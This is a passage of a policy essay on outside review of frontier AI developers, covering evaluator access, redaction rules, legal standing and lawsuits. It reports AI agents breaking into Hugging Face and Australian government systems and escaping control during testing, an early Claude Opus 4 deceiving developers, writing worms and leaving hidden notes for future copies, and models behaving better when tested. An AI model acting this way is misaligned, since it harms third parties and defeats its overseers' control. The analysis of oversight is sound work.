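| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Comment on redactions | May describe them and say whether they were justified | May explain their effect on the conclusions and on readers |
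| Information from staff conversations | No attestation rule reported | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation |

### The dispute over employee-like access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could use the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

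The attestation rule is more restrictive because assessors lack Slack access. An assessor who could read old messages might be able to confirm an engineer's account of a disabled monitor without the company's attestation.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could often approve each member of a research team and that it set different terms for each assessor. It argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but readers can check these points against the published terms. The objection to different terms is the weakest, since people who study a model's internal calculations don't need the same access as people who study its safety tests. The objection to approving team members is stronger. OpenAI has to check that a visitor won't steal anything, but it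 could use the same power to exclude a critic.

OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they provided deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships and that it had a process for confirming things assessors learned informally. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the work to the White House accord but, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's promise. He still welcomed the agreements, because nobody had forced OpenAI to choose credible assessors and give them useful work.

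OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise in the ordinary sense of its words, because few employees need the company's involvement before a serious conversation with a colleague. OpenAI's point that no common standards exist yet is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. But the agreements may still produce important findings, and later phases could fulfil the promise.

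### Reports since the agreements

It's too early to judge either set of terms by its results. Apollo's start date had not been announced when The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported the project. Even if the team had started on the day of the announcement, it would not finish until mid-March 2027.

METR has published several reviews since 15 October, but none clearly resulted from the new arrangement. According to METR, its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since the previous year, so these reviews may be unrelated to the new terms. METR's account of OpenAI's monitoring appeared on 22 October but described work from the summer.

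METR also published a longer investigation of Anthropic on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Even so, the investigation is the best available evidence of how redaction works in practice.

### An unfavourable conclusion based on secret evidence

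The hardest case for publication rules is when a reviewer reaches a damaging conclusion and all the evidence for it is confidential. The review is of little use to the public if the developer can suppress the conclusion. But if the reviewer publishes the conclusion without the evidence, readers have to take it on trust, and the developer can't easily defend itself without revealing confidential information.

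From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

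Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to a German translation of its statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

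Some figures were still made public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR could also publish informal staff polls in which people using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, though it considered the polls very weak evidence.

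Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR said it had seen no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but that it wasn't confident about this. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know why, but it can't find out from the public report. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also said that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations, so readers must trust both METR's honesty and its choice of interpretation.

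McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the information was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a road map" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second reason deserves some weight because it concerns harm to the public as well as to Anthropic. But it could apply to almost any detailed explanation of why AI research is speeding up. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong commercial reasons to control what people learned about its research. An outsider can't tell how much each reason influenced a particular redaction.

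The rules in Anthropic's October agreement might have produced a somewhat better report. Anthropic would have had to show that each redaction fell within a predefined category, and METR could have said whether it found the redaction justified. But if one category covered training methods and computing resources, the report would still have lost much of the same evidence. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could not remove a conclusion just because it was unfavourable, but it could remove all the confidential evidence. A conclusion based only on what an employee said would be harder to publish under those terms. In Anthropic's first tier, the company could block the whole report.

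The problem is less serious when a reviewer criticises reasoning that readers can see. In May 2026, METR published a review of a chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anyone who knows a little about surveys can understand that objection without seeing every answer.

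When evidence must remain secret, a government institute or another evaluator could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether each redaction fits an agreed reason. The public still couldn't check the evidence, but it would have a second reviewer's judgment. Redactions could also expire, since a training method that is valuable in October 2026 may be common knowledge two years later. Readers could then see whether METR had been right.

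Reviewers can also write a private version of a report before the public one. For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, asked the company which non-public information METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The private reports are a fuller record, which a regulator or court could use later if it had the power to demand them.

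### Evaluators' minimum conditions

Evaluators have started to set conditions of their own. METR's proposal of 14 October 2026 asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The AEF-1 standard, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, is more detailed. SecureBio, which helped to write it, applies it as follows:

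- The evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public report.
- The report states which versions of the model the evaluator could use, for how long, and whether this was enough.
- The report discloses funding and other conflicts of interest, and payment never depends on the results.
- The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but it can't redact results to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding.
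- The evaluator says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

Where publication is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context. It corrects its reports if it finds an error or changes its mind.

These conditions would have improved several of the reviews above. The summary of OpenAI's monitoring would have had to say whether redactions mattered. Apollo's agreement meets the condition on unfavourable findings, but its rules on talking to staff fall short of METR's request for private interviews.

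METR's request for timely publication matters because rules on redaction can fail to prevent delays. The work on OpenAI's monitoring ended on 11 August, but the public summary appeared more than ten weeks later. There may have been good reasons for the wait, such as giving OpenAI time to fix the vulnerabilities. But if a company can spend as long as it likes checking a report for secrets, it can release the model first. A fixed period for redactions would prevent this, with a short extension if a serious vulnerability still needed fixing. Public accounts of the October and November agreements don't mention a deadline.

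The conditions also barely cover a developer's refusal to approve a report. SecureBio's policy forbids developers to redact unfavourable results from its model assessments, but under Anthropic's first tier, SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is currently reviewing a chapter of a risk report rather than assessing a model, so the policy may not strictly apply. If SecureBio accepted the same terms for testing a model, Anthropic could block publication of an unfavourable report by withholding approval, without redacting anything.

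## Standing: who has a right to be heard

Standing is a recognised right to take part in a review or to challenge it. The people a model might harm depend on standing for influence because they usually can't bargain with the developer, as evaluators can over what they publish.

### Four separate rights

A law can grant standing in four forms, together or separately:

- The right to comment lets someone submit facts or objections before a decision.
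- The right to a reasoned answer obliges the decision-maker to explain how it dealt with them.
- The right to complain lets someone report a suspected breach of the law to a public authority.
- The right to go to court lets someone ask a judge for a remedy.

A hospital might fear that a forthcoming model will help criminals attack its computers. With only a right to comment, it could warn the developer that the hospital's scanners run on software nobody can update, but the developer would not have to reply. With a right to an answer, it would learn whether the developer had tested the model against such software. If the developer had promised that test in its safety framework and skipped it, the hospital could use a right to complain. It would need to go to court only to stop the release or claim damages, and the lawyers would probably cost far more than writing a comment.

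A legislator can therefore give almost everyone the rights that impose little burden, and reserve the more burdensome right to go to court for fewer people. Environmental law does roughly this, though the United States and Europe differ on who should be able to sue.

### The American test: Lujan

US federal courts apply a standing test from the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding a project that could threaten a protected species. In 1986 the government decided that this duty did not apply to projects in foreign countries. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued on behalf of its members. One had visited the Nile crocodile's habitat in Egypt, and another the habitat of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. Both said they hoped to return and feared that American-funded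 projects would leave fewer animals to see.

The Court required three things of anyone who sues:

- an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent
- a causal link between the injury and the conduct they complain about
- a likelihood that a ruling in their favour would put the injury right.

The Court held that the two members had not shown an injury, because neither had definite plans to go back and "some day" intentions were not enough. Four justices also thought the members had not shown that a ruling in their favor would remedy the injury. The agencies paying for the projects were not parties to the case, and American money covered only a fraction of the cost, so the projects might have gone ahead anyway.

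Justice Scalia's opinion sets a looser standard for people who claim that an agency skipped a required procedure. Someone living beside the site of a federally licensed dam can sue over a missing environmental impact statement, though someone at the other end of the country can't. The neighbor doesn't have to prove that the statement would have stopped the dam, and can sue even if the dam is years from completion.

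The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot open the federal courts to people with no injury of their own. A federal AI law with the same clause would meet the same limit. Justice Kennedy suggested in a separate opinion that Congress could partly address this by recognising a new kind of injury, if it identifies that injury and the people entitled to sue over it. State courts set their own standing rules, which matters because California's suit against OpenAI and the broadest private suit against developers are both in state court.

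### Aarhus: the public concerned

Article 2 of the Aarhus Convention defines "the public concerned" as people who are affected or likely to be affected by an environmental decision, or who have an interest in it. An organisation that promotes environmental protection and meets the requirements of national law automatically counts as having an interest, without having to show that any of its members is personally affected.

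Under Article 9, the public concerned can challenge the approval of a mine or similar project before a court or another independent body, on substance as well as procedure. Countries may require individuals to show a sufficient interest or the impairment of a right, but they must treat a qualifying organisation as having met that requirement. Article 9 also covers private companies that break environmental law, though countries have more freedom to decide who may bring these cases. The procedures must be timely and not prohibitively expensive. Article 3 bars countries from discriminating by citizenship or residence.

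A country could still undermine these rights by setting strict requirements for organisations. Sweden allowed environmental associations to appeal only if they had at least 2,000 members, and only two were large enough. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that threshold in 2009.

### Espoo: notice to other countries

The Espoo Convention of 1991, another treaty negotiated under the United Nations, gives rights to neighbouring countries. If a listed project, such as an oil refinery or a nuclear power station, is likely to cause significant harm across a border, the country planning it must notify the country that may be harmed no later than it informs its own public. The affected country can then take part in the assessment, and its residents must have an opportunity to participate equivalent to that of the planning country's own public. The planning country must take due account of their comments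 in its final decision and give the affected country its reasons.

A country that learns of a project without being formally notified can ask for information. If it and the government responsible for the project disagree about whether harm is likely, either can take that question to an inquiry commission, but the affected country cannot veto the project.

The treaty can apply to very unlikely accidents. Its implementation committee concluded in 2016 that Britain should have notified countries that might be affected by the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, because a severe accident could spread radiation across borders. That reasoning would suit AI better than a rule limited to everyday pollution.

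### A small share of a catastrophic risk

If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths. No authority would approve a quarry with that figure in its impact assessment. But each person's risk from the training run would be only one in a million, and everyone else would bear the same risk.

An American federal court won't necessarily reject a case because many people share the risk. The Supreme Court accepted in 1998 that a concrete injury can count even when it is widespread. Imminence is a bigger obstacle, because a person who sues over future harm generally has to show that it is "certainly impending" or that there is a substantial risk of it. Redress is also difficult, since stopping one developer may do little if its rivals continue. Justice Scalia's example of a dam, whose neighbors can challenge the licensing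 procedure while people across the country cannot, doesn't help much with a risk to everyone. A judge could use it to grant standing to everyone or to no one.

European courts have dealt with shared risks by favouring claims from organisations over claims from individuals. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected four older women's individual claims that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, but it allowed a claim by their association, which had more than 2,000 members, to proceed and ruled in its favour. A similar rule for AI would let people worried about catastrophe be heard through an organisation, without letting everyone sue separately.

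The broadest American attempt so far is Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The fund and three other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

Much of the complaint is based on the companies' own statements, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such statements make it harder for a developer to dismiss the danger as speculation. They are weaker evidence of causation, because an estimate about AI as a whole doesn't show how much risk the next model from Meta or Google would add.

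*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits also claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. This matters for standing because California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private party to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending money to respond to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the money wasn't for the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court took a stricter line in 2024, holding that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The nonprofits therefore probably have a better chance in state court, although standing would only allow them to argue their case. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about suing before a disaster happens.

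### A company that a model broke into

Hugging Face would much more easily have standing to sue for damages in the United States. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and a court can award money for the harm. An order against future testing would be harder to get, because a past injury isn't enough in federal court without a real threat of another.

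The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains evidence of such a threat. It states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Hugging Face would also need to show that it was likely to be targeted again, not just that someone would be.

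A right to comment beforehand would have done little for Hugging Face, because it had no particular reason to think OpenAI's tests concerned it. An authority can find a quarry's neighbours on a map, but an agent that reaches the internet could affect any connected computer. The victims listed in the nonprofits' complaint have nothing obvious in common, and include a university library in New Mexico and the Philadelphia police, who received a false report from an AI agent.

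Consultation before a test would therefore have to involve people who can speak for a whole group, such as security specialists who protect hospitals or public websites. Individual victims would benefit more from a fast way to complain and get an answer. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later. OpenAI's own monitoring should have detected the attack.

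### Australia's Medicare portal

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AFP had described the data as health statistics, but the complaint refers to foreign databases that store sensitive health information. The difference would affect how much harm Australia could prove, but breaking into a government's computers is a concrete injury even if the intruder finds only statistics.

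The Espoo Convention could not have helped, because the United States signed it but never ratified it, and Australia isn't a party. The convention also covers only activities that need a public authority's decision, and an American training run doesn't need one. Even if a similar treaty on AI bound both countries, the American government would have had to predict which country an escaped agent would reach.

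It could notify every government instead. The emails would cost almost nothing, but rival countries would learn from them when an American company was about to train a powerful model. A duty to notify a foreign government promptly after an agent enters its systems would avoid that problem. Australia could then protect its other websites and demand an explanation, though it would have no say in whether the test took place.

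Foreign governments can also sue. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A national government might be more reluctant. Britain, for example, depends on American goodwill for access to new models for safety testing, and suing an American developer could put that access at risk.

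### Downstream businesses

A downstream business builds its product on another company's model. A firm that sells booking software to clinics, for example, may lose customers if a new version of the model starts inventing appointments. Lost revenue is an easy injury to prove, although the firm's contract with the developer may limit what it can claim. The firm may also keep quiet if the developer can cut off its access.

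Businesses that use a model thousands of times a day, such as a booking firm, can provide detailed evidence because they notice when it changes. But their interests often differ from the public's. The booking firm wants a cheap, reliable model soon, and a delay for extra safety tests would cost it money.

Customers can also use the courts to oppose caution. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a case in which AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. Supporters of wide access to the courts should expect some of the new cases to demand faster releases.

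### Future people

People who don't exist yet can't bring a case, and the standing test in *Lujan* makes no exception for them. Article 1 of the Aarhus Convention includes protecting the rights of future generations among its aims, but only living people and existing organisations can bring a challenge under Article 9.

Courts disagree about whether anyone can sue for people not yet born. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let children challenge logging licences on behalf of future generations. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because delaying emissions cuts would restrict the freedom of young people already alive, but it did not recognise individual rights for the unborn. The German reasoning would let a teenager object to a gradual loss of human control over AI, but would not help someone born in 2100.

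Wales gives future people a representative. Under a 2015 law, a commissioner can review how public bodies consider the long term and make recommendations. The bodies must publish a response, and they must follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to achieve the same goal. In effect, an official has the right to comment for future people and receive a reasoned answer. A similar official could comment on frontier models, but the government making the appointment could choose someone unlikely to challenge it.

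### Who can invoke AI law today

The EU's AI Act and the three state laws give outsiders some ways to raise a concern but few to compel a result.

| Law | Who can act | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | A national authority must take the complaint into account |
| EU AI Act, Article 89 | A downstream provider, meaning a business that builds an AI system on a model | The AI Office receives a reasoned complaint, with no deadline for a decision |
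| EU AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts | The European Commission may investigate |
| California SB 53 | The attorney general; members of the public may report serious incidents | The attorney general may sue; a state office may review the public's reports |
| New York RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315 | The attorney general | The attorney general may sue |

Article 85 of the EU AI Act seems to set the lowest bar for standing, since a complainant needs no injury and can live anywhere. Complaints go to a national market surveillance authority, but only the Commission can enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so the authority could at most ask the Commission to act on a complaint about a frontier model. The Act also doesn't require that the complainant receive a reasoned answer. Under the EU's privacy law, by contrast, someone who complains to a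 data protection authority can go to court if it fails to report progress within three months.

Downstream providers have a more direct route under Article 89. Their complaint must identify the model's developer, describe the facts and explain which rule they think the developer broke. Being attacked by an OpenAI agent would not entitle Hugging Face to use Article 89 unless it was also building a system on the model behind that agent. The Act also excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover the attack.

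The scientific panel can send the AI Office an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Its members have expertise that most complainants lack. Outsiders can write to the panel but have no right to make it raise an alert. The Commission doesn't have to investigate after receiving an alert.

In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million for each violation. The state's emergency services office must review incident reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. None of the three state laws appears to let an ordinary person sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. It is less clear whether someone could sue indirectly in California, because the state's Unfair Competition Law sometimes lets people sue over breaches of other laws.

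SB 53 lets employees who assess or manage serious risks sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients, so it would not clearly protect the kind of communication at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other people's systems. He also alleges that its training and testing are a public nuisance, meaning that they endanger a considerable number of people. Neither allegation is a direct claim under SB 53.

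An attorney general can bring these claims much more easily than a private party. He doesn't have to show that he lost money or property, and he can sue over a public nuisance without the special injury that state law requires of a private person. He can also demand documents before suing, which is how his office learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

Even he did not get everything he asked for. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by supplying only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If this is accurate, a member of the public who cannot demand documents would have little hope of proving what happened.

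OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Its rivals have had similar incidents, which is a good argument for industry-wide rules but doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

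Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted the 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. An order to change its practices would probably matter most.

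Other states have asked for court orders that bear directly on outside review. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October, eight states sought orders against self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure that the models shared human values. If the judge grants Florida's request, OpenAI will have to submit to outside review, which Congress has not yet required of any company.

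People who rely on an attorney general also depend on that official's priorities. Hugging Face is not a party to California's case, so it can't decide which remedy to seek or whether to settle. Bonta's office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, but didn't promise to reply. Bonta also faced economic pressure not to sue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI brought $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Another attorney general might not sue under the same pressure.

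### The argument for wide standing

The argument that more people should have these rights runs as follows:

1. A developer's decision can endanger people who never agreed to the risk and may never use the model.
2. Some of them know things that would improve the decision, or have stronger reasons than the developer to look for problems.
3. Public authorities won't always act on their behalf.
4. Compensation can't repair the worst outcomes.
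5. People at risk, or organisations that represent them, should therefore have rights they can use themselves, including before any harm occurs.

After the Hugging Face attack, the first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of incidents that victims can see, but less true of hidden dangers. A member of the public can't know whether an unreleased model could help someone design a virus, though a virologist might know which questions to ask.

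State auditors found many more possible violations involving hiring software in New York City than the city itself had found, which supports the third premise. California's suit shows that authorities do sometimes act, although in that case they acted only after the damage was done.

Anthropic itself has supplied evidence for the fourth. The nonprofits' complaint cites the November filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Losses from such an incident might therefore go uncompensated, whereas Australia could bill OpenAI for repairing its website.

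These premises make a strong case for rights to comment, complain and receive an answer. The case for letting everyone at risk sue developers is weaker, because a legislature could deal with the third premise by giving the authority more staff and letting people sue it when it ignores a well-founded complaint. Judges would then decide whether officials did their job, which they do often, rather than whether a model is safe. This would work in the EU, where the Commission already has powers over frontier models. It would do much less in the United States until some agency has a similar duty to act.

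Critics worry first that if everyone who bears a risk may object, eight billion people qualify. American agencies already handle mass comments by grouping identical letters, as the White House's environmental council did when it withdrew its rules. Grouping will become harder now that anyone can ask a chatbot for 10,000 differently worded letters. An authority could answer each distinct argument once and give no weight to how often it appears. In the courts, Europe's preference for established organisations limits the number of cases without excluding the people those organisations represent.

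Delay is a more serious objection to lawsuits. Appeals under American environmental law ended, on average, 4.2 years after the contested review. A developer that releases a major model every six months would release eight in that time, so a final judgment might concern a model that nobody uses any more. Only a temporary order to stop could arrive early enough, and such an order is very costly if the judge is wrong. Short filing deadlines and a high standard of proof for temporary orders would reduce that cost, but would also make it harder to stop a dangerous release, since most of the evidence is inside the company.

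Competitors could also abuse wide standing. A developer six months behind might sue to delay the leader's model, or quietly pay a campaign group to do it. American courts have often refused to let companies use environmental law to protect purely commercial interests, and a law on AI could do the same. It could also require groups to disclose who funds a case. But a ban on all competitors would be too broad, because it would exclude Hugging Face, which the Los Angeles Times describes as a rival of OpenAI and which has the clearest injury. A better rule would base standing on the type of harm claimed, so that Hugging Face could sue over a break-in but not over lost market share.

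## What effect a review has on the decision

A third-party evaluator's right to be heard is of little use if the decision-maker can ignore its findings, even if the evaluator has good access and is free to publish. It therefore helps to rank reviews by what their findings can make a developer or a public authority do.

### A scale of effect

The table lists the effects a review can have on a decision, from weakest to strongest. It compares a European authority deciding on a mine with a typical developer deciding on a frontier model.

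| Effect | Meaning | European authority | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | The decision-maker receives the findings | Yes | Yes |
| Published | Anyone can read them | Yes | Often, after redactions |
| Answered | The decision-maker must explain how it dealt with them | Yes | Only if it chooses |
| Escalated | A serious finding must go to someone who can overrule the project's managers | Unnecessary, since the company doesn't decide | Only if it chooses |
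| Delaying | The project waits until someone deals with the finding | Yes, if the study is inadequate | Only if it chooses |
| Blocking | The finding can lead to a refusal | Yes | Only if it chooses |

A resident who comments on the mine can oblige the authority to answer, but only the authority can delay or refuse the project. In the United States, commenters are no longer guaranteed an answer. The EU is a partial exception to the last column, because the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the AI Act.

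The scale measures what a review can compel, which may differ from what it achieves. A careful developer might cancel a launch after a private warning, while a careless one might ignore a long public report. A review can also have a strong effect without being public. US law, as Charnock and colleagues note, forbids slaughterhouses from killing animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so an inspector can stop the work without publishing anything.

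### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The bluntest known advice against deploying a model came from Apollo Research, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released the model in May 2025. In scenarios where deception would help it reach a goal, this version deceived its developers so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or inside the company. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed.

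Anthropic included the advice in the model's system card. It attributed the behaviour partly to a broader fault in the early version, which was far too willing to follow instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic's own staff had found this fault at about the same time, and the company reduced it before the release. Anthropic concluded from its own tests, rather than a repeat of Apollo's, that the final version behaved much better.

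Apollo advised against releasing the version it tested, and Anthropic never released it. But it's hard to know whether the advice changed anything, because developers routinely replace early versions and Anthropic says it had already noticed the underlying fault. A more serious weakness is that Apollo didn't test the final version. If it had, the public would have had an outsider's judgment on whether the problem was gone.

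### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports offer more evidence on how a developer responds to criticism. METR published five reviews of these reports or chapters in them between October 2025 and November 2026.

In the first, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of harmful reasoning by something like instinct, without this being obvious from Anthropic's tests. METR considered that unlikely, so its confidence in the low-risk conclusion fell only slightly.

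In March, METR (2026) similarly concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR worried that the model might behave better when it detected a test. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

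METR's May review concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Without other evidence, METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion. But it accepted that the risk was very low, because evidence since the release, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do this work in key fields.

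In both reviews of Opus 4.6, METR relied partly on what had happened after Anthropic released the model. A reviewer could reasonably do this in May, but that evidence didn't exist when the release was decided in February. If METR had been able to delay the launch, it would have had to decide using a report that didn't support its own conclusion, about a model that later seemed to be fine. Supporters of stronger review would say that Anthropic should have had to produce better evidence first, while opponents would say that the delay would have achieved nothing. This case can't settle the disagreement, which depends on how often a model released on equally thin evidence would turn out to be dangerous, and how much harm it would do.

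METR's criticism affected the documents. Anthropic gave METR a new version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report within three weeks of the original, and METR expected the company to also revise the February chapter on automated research. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. A developer working at this speed can accept every criticism of a report and still be running a model that the review doesn't cover.

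METR reviewed Anthropic's August report twice, on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November review, METR also had extensive internal data.

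METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR had complained that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully, and by November METR had evidence of such a speed-up. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

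Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat, he promised that within weeks the company would report where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and announce new safety measures. METR's finding prompted this promise, but Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

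Crossing the threshold might not slow Anthropic down anyway. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the current policy abandons Anthropic's earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

### OpenAI's examples and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its release decisions. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two kinds of work other than ordinary testing.

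In 2025, OpenAI was about to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, so it tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them to do harm. The experiments needed more computing power and expertise than most outsiders have, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its methods and results. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

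For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to try biological scenarios of their own on a model that would answer any request. The specialists scored how much the model would help experts like themselves and how much it would help novices. OpenAI used the results in its overall assessment before both launches, but it doesn't say what it would have done if the scores had been worse.

OpenAI doesn't name a launch that it delayed or cancelled because of an outsider's finding, but it does seem willing to fix problems. It strengthened the safeguards on these two products after British government testers broke them. Anthropic also fixed a bug that left some of its agents unmonitored less than 24 hours after METR found it, according to Charnock and colleagues. Fixing a bug is much easier for a company than postponing a major product, though.

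OpenAI apparently based its most drastic decision about a release on its own tests. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

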